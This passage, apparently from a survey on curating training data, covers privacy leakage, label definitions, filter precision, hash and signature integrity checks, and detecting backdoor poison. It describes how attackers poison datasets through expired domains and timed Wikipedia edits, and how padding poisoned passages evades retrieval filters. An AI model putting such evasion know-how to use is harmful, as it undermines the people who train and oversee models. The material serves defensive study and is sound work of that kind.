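People usually publish with an audience in mind. A member of a forum for recovering gamblers may write for other members and rely on employers never looking there. Lermen and colleagues call this protection practical obscurity. Anyone can read the information, but finding it and connecting it to a person takes more effort than most people will make.

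Copying a forum into a public dataset makes its posts easier to find, because anyone can search them together with millions of other pages. Downloaded copies also keep a post after its author deletes the original. The person at risk may not be the author. A parent who describes a child's illness to other parents has made the child's medical history public, and the child had no say in it. A page being open to a crawler is therefore weak evidence that the people mentioned on it would accept its use in training.

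There is a serious case against treating every record that names a person as privacy-sensitive, particularly for public records. Governments publish court judgments, land registers and lists of company directors so that people can use them for purposes the publisher did not foresee. A rule that removed every named person would also remove records of what ministers decided and which companies a court fined, and would favour people with something to hide.

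The preamble to the European Union's data protection regulation says that data protection "is not an absolute right" and must be balanced against other rights, including freedom of expression and information. It describes the value of research based on registries of medical and social data, and cites archives on totalitarian regimes and genocide as a reason to allow further use of personal data. California's exemption for truthful information on matters of public concern rests on similar reasoning.

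The argument is convincing for a minister's decisions or a company's list of directors. It is much weaker for the home addresses, signatures and dates of birth in the same registers, because a language model can learn who ran a company without learning where that person lives. Maintainers can often keep the record and mask those details.

### Identifiers that models repeat

A public dataset exposes the personal information in it to anyone who opens the file, even if no model is ever trained on it. A model trained on the dataset can also expose that information, because models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. Under California's privacy law, the forms that personal information can take include AI systems that can output it.

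Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often language models reproduce personal information from their training data. They searched the Pile, a public dataset of 383 billion tokens, and confirmed by hand 483 email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers. They then tested six Pythia models, all trained on the Pile. They prompted each model with up to 80 tokens that immediately preceded an identifier in the original document, and the model continued the text by always choosing the most likely next token. They counted a success only if the model reproduced the whole identifier exactly.

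The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The table gives the rates for four of the six models:

| Parameters | Email addresses | IP addresses | Phone numbers | Phone numbers with +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3% | 4.7% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 billion | 12.6% | 7.9% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
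| 6.9 billion | 19.6% | 14.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The phone figures amount to six numbers at most for any model, so the differences between them mean little.

A model that produces a correct identifier has not necessarily memorized it. If a prompt mentions Maria Jensen of Example University, a model can guess maria.jensen@example.edu without having seen it. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate guessing from memory. For each identifier, they found the longest string of characters it shared with the prompt and divided that string's length by the identifier's length. A score of 0.9 means the prompt already contained nine tenths of the identifier.

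In tests of three multilingual models in 32 languages, the largest, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers from the text before them. The average score was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it missed. Some of the phone numbers it got right followed a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. The success rate was close to zero for prompts that gave away less than half of an email address.

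Subramani and colleagues did not control for such clues, so guesses probably account for some of their 19.6%. But the two studies used different models and datasets, so one study's results cannot simply be used to correct the other's figures.

Guessing from a name in the prompt also cannot explain every leak. *On the Privacy of LLMs (2026)* describes a test in which researchers prompted the model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with an email header that had nothing after "From", "To" and "Subject". Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses from a collection of emails in its training data from the energy company Enron. The researchers checked every address against that data because a model asked for an email address will nearly always produce something that looks like one.

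Models can repeat real identifiers, but the risk for any one identifier is hard to estimate and may often be small. There is still a case for removing identifiers when the risk is low, because few of them teach a model anything useful and the maintainer can remove them from the public file at the same time.

### How labels change a detection rate

A detection rate is only as meaningful as the labels that mark which records contain personal information, and benchmarks disagree about what to label. SPY counts an identifier only if it belongs to the author of the text. Other benchmarks differ on whether the last four digits of a card number count.

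Hsu and Berlin measured the effect of such disagreements. For each of their 12 categories, they wrote a definition covering what belongs in it, what evidence the text must provide and how to treat awkward cases. A language model, GPT-5 Mini, then used these definitions to relabel the AI4Privacy and Nemotron-PII benchmarks.

The biggest changes were in five AI4Privacy categories: card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers. In each category, between 59% and 86% of the examples that were positive under either set of labels were positive only under the original labels. Most of these examples resembled the passport sentence above. A word that names the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2% of the examples that were positive under both sets, but in only 0.24% of those that were positive only under the original labels. On Nemotron-PII, the relabelling mostly added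 positives, chiefly IP addresses inside web addresses.

A detector's measured detection rate depends on whether the labels require context showing what a number is. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 sentences as containing a social security number, but only 20 of them give any sign of what kind of number it is. A detector that flags 18 of those 20 and 6 of the other 80 has a detection rate of 24% under the original labels and 90% under labels that require context.

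The real figures are just as far apart. These are the detection rates for Hsu and Berlin's own detector on AI4Privacy, with the same outputs scored against both sets of labels:

| Category | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 23.7% | 92.3% |
| Driving licence number | 30.6% | 90.9% |
| Tax number | 39.4% | 85.4% |
| Passport number | 74.0% | 96.7% |
| Card number | 95.5% | 97.6% |

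The detection rate for card numbers barely changes under the new labels, but this is misleading because false positives increase. To reach 95.5% under the original labels, the detector must have flagged most of the examples that are harmless under the new labels, and all of those flags now count as false positives.

The new labels are also imperfect. Hsu and Berlin asked two stronger language models to judge a sample of the disagreements, 50 for each category. On the five AI4Privacy categories, the judges preferred the new labels 68% and 72% of the time, and the original labels in the rest. For the added IP addresses, they agreed with the new labels almost every time. Hsu and Berlin also trained their detector on labels made with the same definitions, which gives it an advantage when it is scored by those definitions.

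A published detection rate is hard to use without its definition of a privacy-sensitive record, and two detectors are comparable only if they were scored against the same labels. To get a figure for a particular dataset, a maintainer has to write down what should count as privacy-sensitive, label a sample of the dataset by that definition, and test the detector on that sample.

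## Why rare records make detection rates misleading

When bad records are rare, most of the records a filter flags will be harmless, even if it catches 98% of bad records and flags only 5% of harmless ones. To work out how likely a flagged record is to be bad, a maintainer also needs the prevalence, which is the share of records in the dataset that are bad.

### From detection rate to precision

Call the prevalence *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. In a dataset of *N* records, the filter flags *N* × *p* × *d* bad records and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

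precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The detector in the earlier example of 100 records had a precision of 47% when one record in ten was bad. If only one in 1,000 were bad, the same detection rate of 80% and false positive rate of 10% would give a precision of 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or 0.8%.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson pointed it out in 2000 for software that detects intruders on computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still raised false alarms on about one in 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

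A filter's precision on one dataset is a poor guide to its precision on another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that if nearly all the test records are bad, precision will be close to 100% whatever the false positive rate. For example, if 99% of a test set is bad and a filter catches 98% of the bad records, its precision is 99.5% even if it also flags half of the harmless ones.

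### 250 poisoned records among 100 million

Suppose a dataset of 100 million records contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Suppose also that a filter has a detection rate of 98.44% and a false positive rate of 5.38%, the averages that *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reported for a filter of image-text data.

The filter finds 250 × 0.9844, or about 246 poisoned records. It also flags 99,999,750 × 0.0538, or about 5.4 million harmless ones. Only about one in 22,000 flagged records is poisoned. A better detection rate would barely help, since catching all 250 would only improve this to about one in 21,500.

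For half the flags to be right, the filter could flag only as many harmless records as poisoned ones. That allows 246 false positives among almost 100 million harmless records, or about 2.5 in a million. The best intrusion detectors mentioned above had a false positive rate 400 times higher.

Personal information is much more common. If 1% of the records contain it, a filter with the same two rates finds 984,400 of them and also flags 5.3 million harmless records, so only about 16% of the flagged records contain personal information. A false positive rate of 1% would raise that share to about half. The 1% prevalence is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers alone in 0.41% of a set of real chatbot conversations.

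The table applies the same two rates to 100 million records at different prevalences:

| Share of records that are bad | Bad records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.2 million | 2.7 million | 94.8% |
| 10% | 9.8 million | 4.8 million | 67.0% |
| 1% | 984,400 | 5.3 million | 15.6% |
| 0.1% | 98,440 | 5.4 million | 1.8% |
| 0.00025% (250 records) | 246 | 5.4 million | 0.005% |

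The poison example probably overstates how well the filter works, because it uses rates that Li and colleagues measured on data with a much higher share of poison. One of their tests had 600 poisoned records among 100,000, which is 2,400 times the share assumed here. When they varied the share for one attack, the filter found none of the poison at any tested share below 5%.

Detection rates can also depend on where the test data came from. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a test of a detector for malicious Android apps. The detector caught 96% of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless apps came from Google Play, but only 85% when both came from Google Play. It had partly learned to recognise the store. A poison filter can also score well by recognising the source if all the poison in its test came from one generator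 and all the clean text came from somewhere else.

### When low precision is acceptable

Deleting 5.4 million harmless records to remove 246 poisoned ones may be reasonable. The harmless records make up 5.4% of the dataset, while the ordinary filters for Olmo 3 discarded about 85% of the web pages they processed. If the deleted records resemble the remaining ones, a model trained without them will probably be about as good as one trained on the full dataset.

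*Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared deletion with closer review for a different kind of unwanted text, documents that could teach a model hazardous biology. The team either deleted every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist or passed those documents to a classifier for further review. Deleting them all gave the lowest score on a test of hazardous knowledge and lowered scores on tests of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

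Low precision is also acceptable when a fast first filter only has to narrow the search for later stages. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes such a cascade, used to select factual documents for training a language model. Running the larger classifier on the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time. Putting faster filters before it kept about 95% of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the computation.

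Suppose a second filter examines the 5.4 million flagged records in the poison example, catches 95% of the poison among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That leaves about 54,000 flagged records, 234 of them poisoned. At a minute per record, a person could read these in 900 hours, compared with about 45 working years for all 5.4 million. But this assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to flag the same unusual but harmless records, the second filter will remove far fewer of them.

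Low precision is a bigger problem when the harmless records are hard to replace, such as text in a language with little online writing. False positives may also be concentrated in one kind of data. Li and colleagues' filter removed 41% of one source and 6% of another from a poison-free mixture of four image-text sources. A maintainer also should not ban or publicly accuse a contributor because of a flag that is almost certainly wrong.

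The number of flags also cannot show whether anyone has poisoned the dataset. With the rates above, a completely clean dataset would produce 5,380,000 flags on average, and one with 250 poisoned records would produce 5,380,233. Small errors in the estimated false positive rate would hide that difference.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad record scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks records, so it does not depend on the threshold for flagging a record or the proportion of records that are bad.

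A very high AUROC does not guarantee that a maintainer can find a usable threshold. Suppose that all 250 poisoned records score above 99% of the 100 million harmless records but below the other 1%. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold low enough to catch even one poisoned record also flags a million harmless ones.

A threshold can also fail because the developer chose it on data that differ from the data the detector later screens. Kumar and Sahaym showed this in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) for retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a language model answer a question. Attackers can plant false documents for these systems to find, so developers add filters that screen each document before the model reads it. Kumar and Sahaym trained a filter on medical text, where the poisoned passages were much shorter than the genuine ones. It caught every poisoned passage in the first test.

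They then padded the poisoned passages to normal length with shuffled words from genuine documents. At the threshold they had set, the filter now missed 98.6% of the poison, but its AUROC was still 0.953, so the AUROC alone would not have revealed the failure. The padding had lowered the passages' scores below the threshold, though most still scored higher than genuine documents. With a new threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the filter would have missed 32.1% of the poison.

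Kumar and Sahaym also surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against this kind of poisoning. Twelve gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence actually used, so readers cannot tell how many genuine documents those defences would block. The survey covers only retrieval systems, where a filter examines a handful of documents for each question, and the proportion may differ for evaluations of training data filters.

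A filter's actual false positive rate can be much higher than its target. One filter had a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean documents, but it flagged 10.3% of them. On 100 million clean records, that would produce more than ten million false positives instead of one million. Maintainers can reduce this risk by setting the threshold on data like their own, as Hsu and Berlin did when they used real conversations to set thresholds for personal-information detectors. Maintainers should then report the detection rate and the false positive rate at that threshold, and compare detectors at the same false positive rate.

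### Estimating what a filter missed

A maintainer can fairly easily check the records a filter has flagged by labeling a random sample and counting the bad ones. The bad records it missed are harder to count because they are scattered among everything else. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) reports a test in which a keyword filter judged nearly 95% of 1.7 million online comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. Since 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that flagged nothing would have been right about 94% of the time.

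Labelling a random sample of the unflagged records gives an estimate of the share that is bad. Lawyers who search large document collections call this share elusion, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). Multiplying elusion by the number of unflagged records gives an estimate of how many bad records were missed. The detection rate is then the number of bad records flagged divided by the total number flagged and missed.

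Hand labels can reveal large differences between detectors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a public collection of 400,000 scanned documents, tested four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents. The best found 97% of the documents containing a US Social Security number, and the worst found 70%.

This method needs more labels when missed records are rarer. To estimate elusion *q* to within a fifth of its true value with 95% confidence, a maintainer needs about 96 × (1 − *q*)/*q* labels. In Wei and colleagues' test, 4.1% of the unflagged comments were toxic, so about 2,200 labels would be enough. In the personal-information example above, the filter misses 15,600 records, or about one in 6,000 of those it leaves unflagged, so the same accuracy requires roughly 580,000 labels. In the poison example, it misses four records among 94.6 million, so a maintainer would have to label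 about 24 million to expect to find one.

Finding no bad records in a random sample limits how common they are likely to be, but a large dataset could still contain many. If a share *r* of the records is bad, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 contains none is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.1%, so a maintainer who finds none can say with 95% confidence only that no more than about 0.1% of the records are bad. In a dataset of 100 million, that could still be 100,000 records, or 400 times the 250 in the poison example.

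Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three because the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. To show that a dataset of 100 million records contains no more than 250 bad ones, a maintainer would have to label 1.2 million records and find no bad ones. *SignalCount* (2026) describes a tool that estimates counts in large collections and uses a similar rule to avoid reporting a range of zero to zero, which the sample can't justify. The rule also applies to false positives. A filter that flags none of 10,000 harmless test records could still flag 30,000 harmless records in a dataset of 100 million.

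All these calculations assume that the person labelling a record can tell whether it is bad. That is often true of passport numbers but not of poison, so finding no poison in a sample puts an upper bound only on the amount of poison that the labeller would recognise.

**Sampling by source** makes sure that small parts of a dataset get some attention. Suppose the unflagged records consist of 90 million web pages, 9 million code files and 1 million forum posts, and a maintainer labels 1,000 of each for personal information:

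| Source | Unflagged records | Bad records in a sample of 1,000 | Estimated number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 90 million | 1 | 90,000 |
| Code files | 9 million | 5 | 45,000 |
| Forum posts | 1 million | 40 | 40,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 46 | 175,000 |

The estimate has to account for the size of each source. Applying the overall rate of 46 in 3,000 across all sources would give 1.5 million missed records, almost nine times too many. The sample also shows that forum posts need a better filter. A single random sample of 3,000 would probably not reveal this because it would include only about 30 forum posts. The figure for web pages is much less certain because it depends on one record, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,000 to 500,000.

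*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used the same method to check a literature review. A second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers, including at least two from each of 41 categories. After weighting the categories by size, the paper estimated that 4.5% of the exclusions were mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 8.4%.

A maintainer can also group records by a classifier's score and label more of those in the doubtful middle range. Wei and colleagues found that this could halve the number of labels needed. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which records are bad.

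Planting known test records avoids the problem of rarity. The maintainer adds, for example, 1,000 bad records to a copy of the dataset, runs the filter and counts how many it flags. If it flags 984, its detection rate for records of that kind is about 98%, give or take one percentage point. The test needs no further labelling and can cover the whole curation pipeline. For personal information, the maintainer should use invented identifiers and vary their format and surrounding text, since real ones rarely appear in neatly written sentences.

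Tests on planted records overstate a filter's performance against an adversary because the maintainer can plant only known attacks. Draganov and colleagues ran filters that caught every record containing a known trigger but at most 6% of the poison from their own attack. Even a familiar attack can get past a filter after a small change. A published filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested missed 19% of poisoned passages that began with the exact question the attacker was targeting. When they deleted the question and changed nothing else, the filter missed 76%.

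Planted test records can reveal a filter's weaknesses, but a filter that catches them all may still miss every record from an attacker who checked the text against it first.

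## Checking whether a record has changed and where it came from

A maintainer can catch some poisoned records without knowing what poisoned data looks like. If someone replaces a record after the maintainer has reviewed it, comparing the two versions reveals the change. This comparison checks integrity, meaning whether the record is still the one the maintainer reviewed, but it does not test whether the record is harmless. An unchanged record can contain a stranger's passport number, and a website may alter an image for ordinary reasons.

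### Exact and perceptual hashes

Maintainers can make this comparison by storing a hash of each record instead of a second copy. A hash is a short fingerprint, which pipelines already use to find exact duplicates. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns any file into a value of 64 characters. The value begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 over the older MD5, because an attacker may be able to give a poisoned file the same MD5 hash as a clean one.

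Checking whole files by their hashes is routine in some fields. *Public Battery Field Data* (2026) downloaded 7,209 files of battery measurements from 37 public releases. The hosts had published hashes for 5,935 of them, and all matched. For the other 1,274, it could only record its own hashes, so that later users can confirm they have the same version. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset of dog-waste photographs, also identifies its files by their hashes, so any altered version gets a new identifier.

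An exact hash also changes when a website compresses or crops an image. Perceptual hashes tolerate such changes, as *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025) explains, because they depend on what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the image to a grid of grey squares and records 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. If four squares have brightness 200, 180, 40 and 60, the average is 120 and the hash is 1100. A compressed copy might have 197, 182, 43 and 58, which still give 1100.

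### Images that change after review

Most of the concern about changed records goes back to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied datasets that maintainers distribute as lists of image addresses. If the owner of a domain name in one of those addresses lets it expire, anyone can buy the name and serve a different image from the old address. The caption stays the same because it is in the maintainer's list, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the new image. The paper calls this split-view poisoning.

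They looked up every domain in ten datasets in 2022, and later added three newer ones. The table shows some of the results, with the share of images that an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains:

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 | SHA-256 hashes of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the study |
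| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | No, only perceptual hashes |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the study |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 276 million | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | No |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the study |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the study |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Far fewer images can be enough to poison a model. For each of ten target pictures, the team replaced 1,000 images in its own copy of LAION-400M, then trained an image-text model on the result. The model gave six of the ten the wrong label the team had chosen. In a second test, about 90% of the harmless pictures the team targeted triggered a filter for sexual content.

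People were still downloading these datasets years after release. The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker who owned those domains could have poisoned.

### What hashes protect and what they discard

To fix this, the maintainer can publish a SHA-256 hash of each image, and the download software can discard any image that does not match its hash. The maintainers of six datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. These were the four datasets marked in the table and two others from LAION. Carlini's team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged.

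DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also includes image hashes, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). For example, one record in mdh98's *datacomp_hf*, a copy of some DataComp records, contains the URL of a casserole photograph, its caption, its original size of 600 by 491 pixels, and a SHA-256 value beginning ac9f0224.

Published hashes protect only people who check them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study. The study examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes.

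The check also rejects many harmless images. The team compared the original 2018 files of CC3M with a 2023 download. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would discard 62% of the images still available and leave a third of the original dataset.

Nearly all of those changes were probably harmless. The team searched CC3M for domains that had both changed owner and served visibly different images, and found one, where a domain reseller was showing adverts. The hash check therefore detects every replaced image, but its false positive rate is around 60% after five years. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because many users prefer the extra images to the protection.

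A perceptual hash would keep most of the resized images, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. COYO-700M's hashes have this weakness. Comparing embeddings may not solve the false positive problem. When the researchers compared LAION-400M images this way, with a strict threshold, they counted 175 million as modified within five months of release.

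Maintainers can reduce the losses by checking their own lists. In *AI Data Security* (IC3, the FBI's centre for reporting internet crime, 2025), security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand advise them to download the data again periodically and review or remove whatever has changed. If a changed image is only a smaller copy of the original, the maintainer can publish a new hash for it. Hosting the images directly would avoid the problem, but storage costs, privacy and copyright often rule that out.

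### Encyclopedia snapshots

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but model developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If a snapshot copies an article between a malicious edit and its reversal, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker can estimate when to make the edit because the snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order.

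Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history, without making any edits themselves, to estimate how often a malicious edit timed just before a snapshot would be included in it. They could predict when the snapshot process would reach an article to within about an hour, and 32% of reversals took longer than that. They conservatively estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

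An attacker is unlikely to reach those rates across all of Wikipedia, because it limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. But an attacker may not need to, because at a success rate of 6.5%, about 3,850 edits would put 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot.

Copying articles in random order would make it harder for an attacker to predict when a given article will be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying were spread over 24 hours, a malicious edit would have only about a 10% chance of being copied before editors detected it. This assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

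Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day before release and apply any reversals that trusted moderators make in the meantime. About half of the reversals in the editing history happened within five minutes and 90% within a day. A day's delay would therefore leave a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay.

A dataset maintainer can do something similar without Wikipedia's help by leaving out recent edits, because the editing history gives the time of each one. But going back to the version from a day earlier could restore vandalism that the latest edit removed, so the maintainer has to drop recent additions and keep recent reversals. None of these measures helps with an edit that nobody notices, and edits are more likely to go unnoticed in articles with little activity and in languages with few moderators.

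Ordinary web pages have no moderators to wait for and no reviewed original to compare against. For these, IC3 suggests relying on agreement between sources, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes poisoning harder for an attacker who controls one site. But the same rule would favour keeping the fertiliser comment, because a bot has already posted it on thousands of pages.

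### Fingerprints of whole datasets

When a maintainer finds that a dataset is poisoned, other maintainers need to know whether they have copied from it. In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released *Datasig*, a prototype that estimates how many records two datasets share without access to the records themselves. It uses MinHash, which pipelines use to find similar pages, but treats each whole record as one item.

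Datasig first hashes every record. It then applies many different functions, each of which gives every record a number that is effectively random, and keeps only the smallest number from each function. Suppose dataset A contains records *w*, *x* and *y*, and dataset B contains *x*, *y* and *z*. They share two of four distinct records, so their true overlap is 50%. Four functions might give these numbers:

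| Function | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* | Smallest in A | Smallest in B | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 | No |

The smallest numbers match whenever the record with the lowest number overall is in both datasets. The chance of this equals the overlap, so the share of matches, here two out of four, estimates the overlap. Trail of Bits uses 400 functions, which keeps the error to about five percentage points. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it estimated a 52.5% overlap between the training set and half of that set. The true overlap was 50%.

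Comparing fingerprints is accurate enough to show that one dataset is largely a copy of another, but not to find a small amount of poison. If someone replaced 250 records in a dataset of 100 million, the fingerprints before and after would be identical 99.8% of the time. If a maintainer added a compromised dataset of 100,000 records to a collection, bringing it to 100 million, the fingerprints of the two would have nothing in common about two times in three. Fingerprints can also make datasets of the same photographs look different, because a re-encoded copy has different bytes and counts as a different record.

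### Signatures and provenance records

An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace a hash published beside it. A digital signature prevents this. The maintainer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature without the secret key.

The joint guidance, co-written by the US intelligence agency NSA (2025), recommends that maintainers sign the original dataset and that anyone who later changes it sign the revision, using methods that should withstand quantum computers. It also calls for a signed log of changes that people can add to but not delete from. Developers should check the data again just before training and stop if the check fails.

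Signatures still require users to trust the maintainer, who could give different people different versions. An intruder could also steal the maintainer's key. Carlini and colleagues propose a public log of each dataset's addresses, captions and hashes, so that users can confirm they all received the same list.

Provenance is the documented origin of a record and the changes made to it since. Several formats store this information so that software can read it. Croissant, a format for describing datasets from the industry group MLCommons, has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. SPDX 3.0, a standard for listing the components of software, has fields for how a dataset was collected and whether it contains sensitive personal information. For individual images and other media, content credentials attach signed information about who made a file and how it was edited. These credentials do not show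 whether the content is true.

These formats depend on someone filling them in correctly. They are most useful for datasets that a known group assembled from known sources. A crawled page usually has only an address and a date, and the address does not identify who wrote each part of the page.

### Filtering by who could have written the text

Graf and colleagues propose three ways to deal with text that outsiders add to web pages. They have not tested any of them, so there are no detection rates or false positive rates to compare.

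The first is to separate comments from the main text during extraction, then delete them or apply stricter filters to them. On the page about roses, this would remove the fertiliser advert and the reader's phone number. It would also remove useful discussion, and the software would have to recognise comments on sites with many different layouts.

A maintainer could instead mark pages that let people post without an account. In one Common Crawl sample, Graf and colleagues found 372,883 pages with comment systems, of which 84,429 (23%) had forms open to anyone. Most of the open forms were on sites that use WordPress, a popular publishing program. Marking whole pages is easier than separating the comments, but it penalises a blogger's own writing for what a stranger could add below it. A determined attacker could also register accounts and post on pages that aren't marked.

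The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Honest readers add comments too, so this would work better for choosing which text to examine than for deciding what to delete. Pipelines like the one for Olmo 3 would also have to compare the copies before discarding the older ones.

### Poison that was there from the start

All the integrity checks above compare a record with an earlier version, so they will miss a record that someone poisoned before the first review. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. If an attacker had replaced those images before the maintainers computed exact hashes, the hash check would have accepted the replacements and rejected the originals.

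Hashes that a maintainer adds years later can't reveal changes made before they were computed. Nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes probably describe a later download, including anything that people had replaced by then. A matching hash also doesn't show that the text was sound when it was crawled. Nobody tampered with the meaningless Nepenthes page in FineWeb after the crawl, so its hash will match in every copy of that release.

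## Finding poison as an outlying group in a trained model

A record poisoned before the maintainer's first review may still stand out once a model has trained on it. To learn a backdoor, a model has to respond strongly to the trigger, so records containing the trigger can end up close together in the model's embeddings and far from other records, even if each looks ordinary.

Poisoned records that look like ordinary mistakes when judged one at a time can stand out as a group in a trained model. For example, the film review "Best indie of the year, so far -travelerthehorse" with the label "negative" has an odd signature and a wrong label, but any large dataset contains mistakes like these. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) planted hundreds of positive reviews with that signature and label, then trained a classifier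 on the data. In the classifier's embeddings, the "negative" reviews split into groups of 4,798 and 479, and the signature was among the most typical words of the smaller group.

The training is essential. Chen and colleagues correctly sorted only 59% of handwritten digit images into poisoned and clean when they used the raw pixels, but 99.97% when they used embeddings from a model trained on the same images.

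All methods in this family assume that poison and clean data separate somewhere inside the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls this assumption latent separability and points out that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that violates it.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed the following procedure:

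1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Collect the embeddings of all records with the same label, such as every image labelled "bird".
3. Subtract their average, so that the embeddings are centred on zero.
4. Find the direction in which they vary most.
5. Measure how far each record lies along that direction, and square the result to get its score.
6. Remove the top scorers, do the same for every other label, and train a new model on what is left.

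Suppose one label has 95 clean records and 5 poisoned ones, and each embedding has two numbers. The clean records are centred on (0, 0) with a variance of 1 in each direction, and the poisoned ones are all at (10, 0). The average of all 100 is (0.5, 0). The variance is 5.7 along the first axis and 0.95 along the second, so each record's score is its squared distance from the average along the first axis. Each poisoned record scores (10 − 0.5)², or about 90, and the clean records average 1 + 0.5², or 1.25.

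If the poisoned records are at (1, 0) instead, the overall average becomes (0.05, 0). Each poisoned record then scores (1 − 0.05)², or about 0.9, which is below the clean records' average score of just over 1. If the clean records follow a bell curve, about a third of them score higher than the poisoned ones, so removing the top scorers removes only clean records.

The variance that poison adds depends on its amount as well as its distance. If a share *ε* of the records lies at a distance *Δ* from the clean average, it adds *ε*(1 − *ε*)*Δ*² to the variance in that direction, which is 4.75 in the first example. With 250 poisoned records in a class of a million, the same distance of 10 would add only 0.025, and ordinary variation in another direction could easily be larger.

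Tran and colleagues proved that the poison is separable if *Δ*² is at least 6*σ*²/*ε*, where *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. When *σ*² is 1, the distance must be at least about 11 if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 155 if 0.025% is. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the method works on the first example, which falls just short of it.

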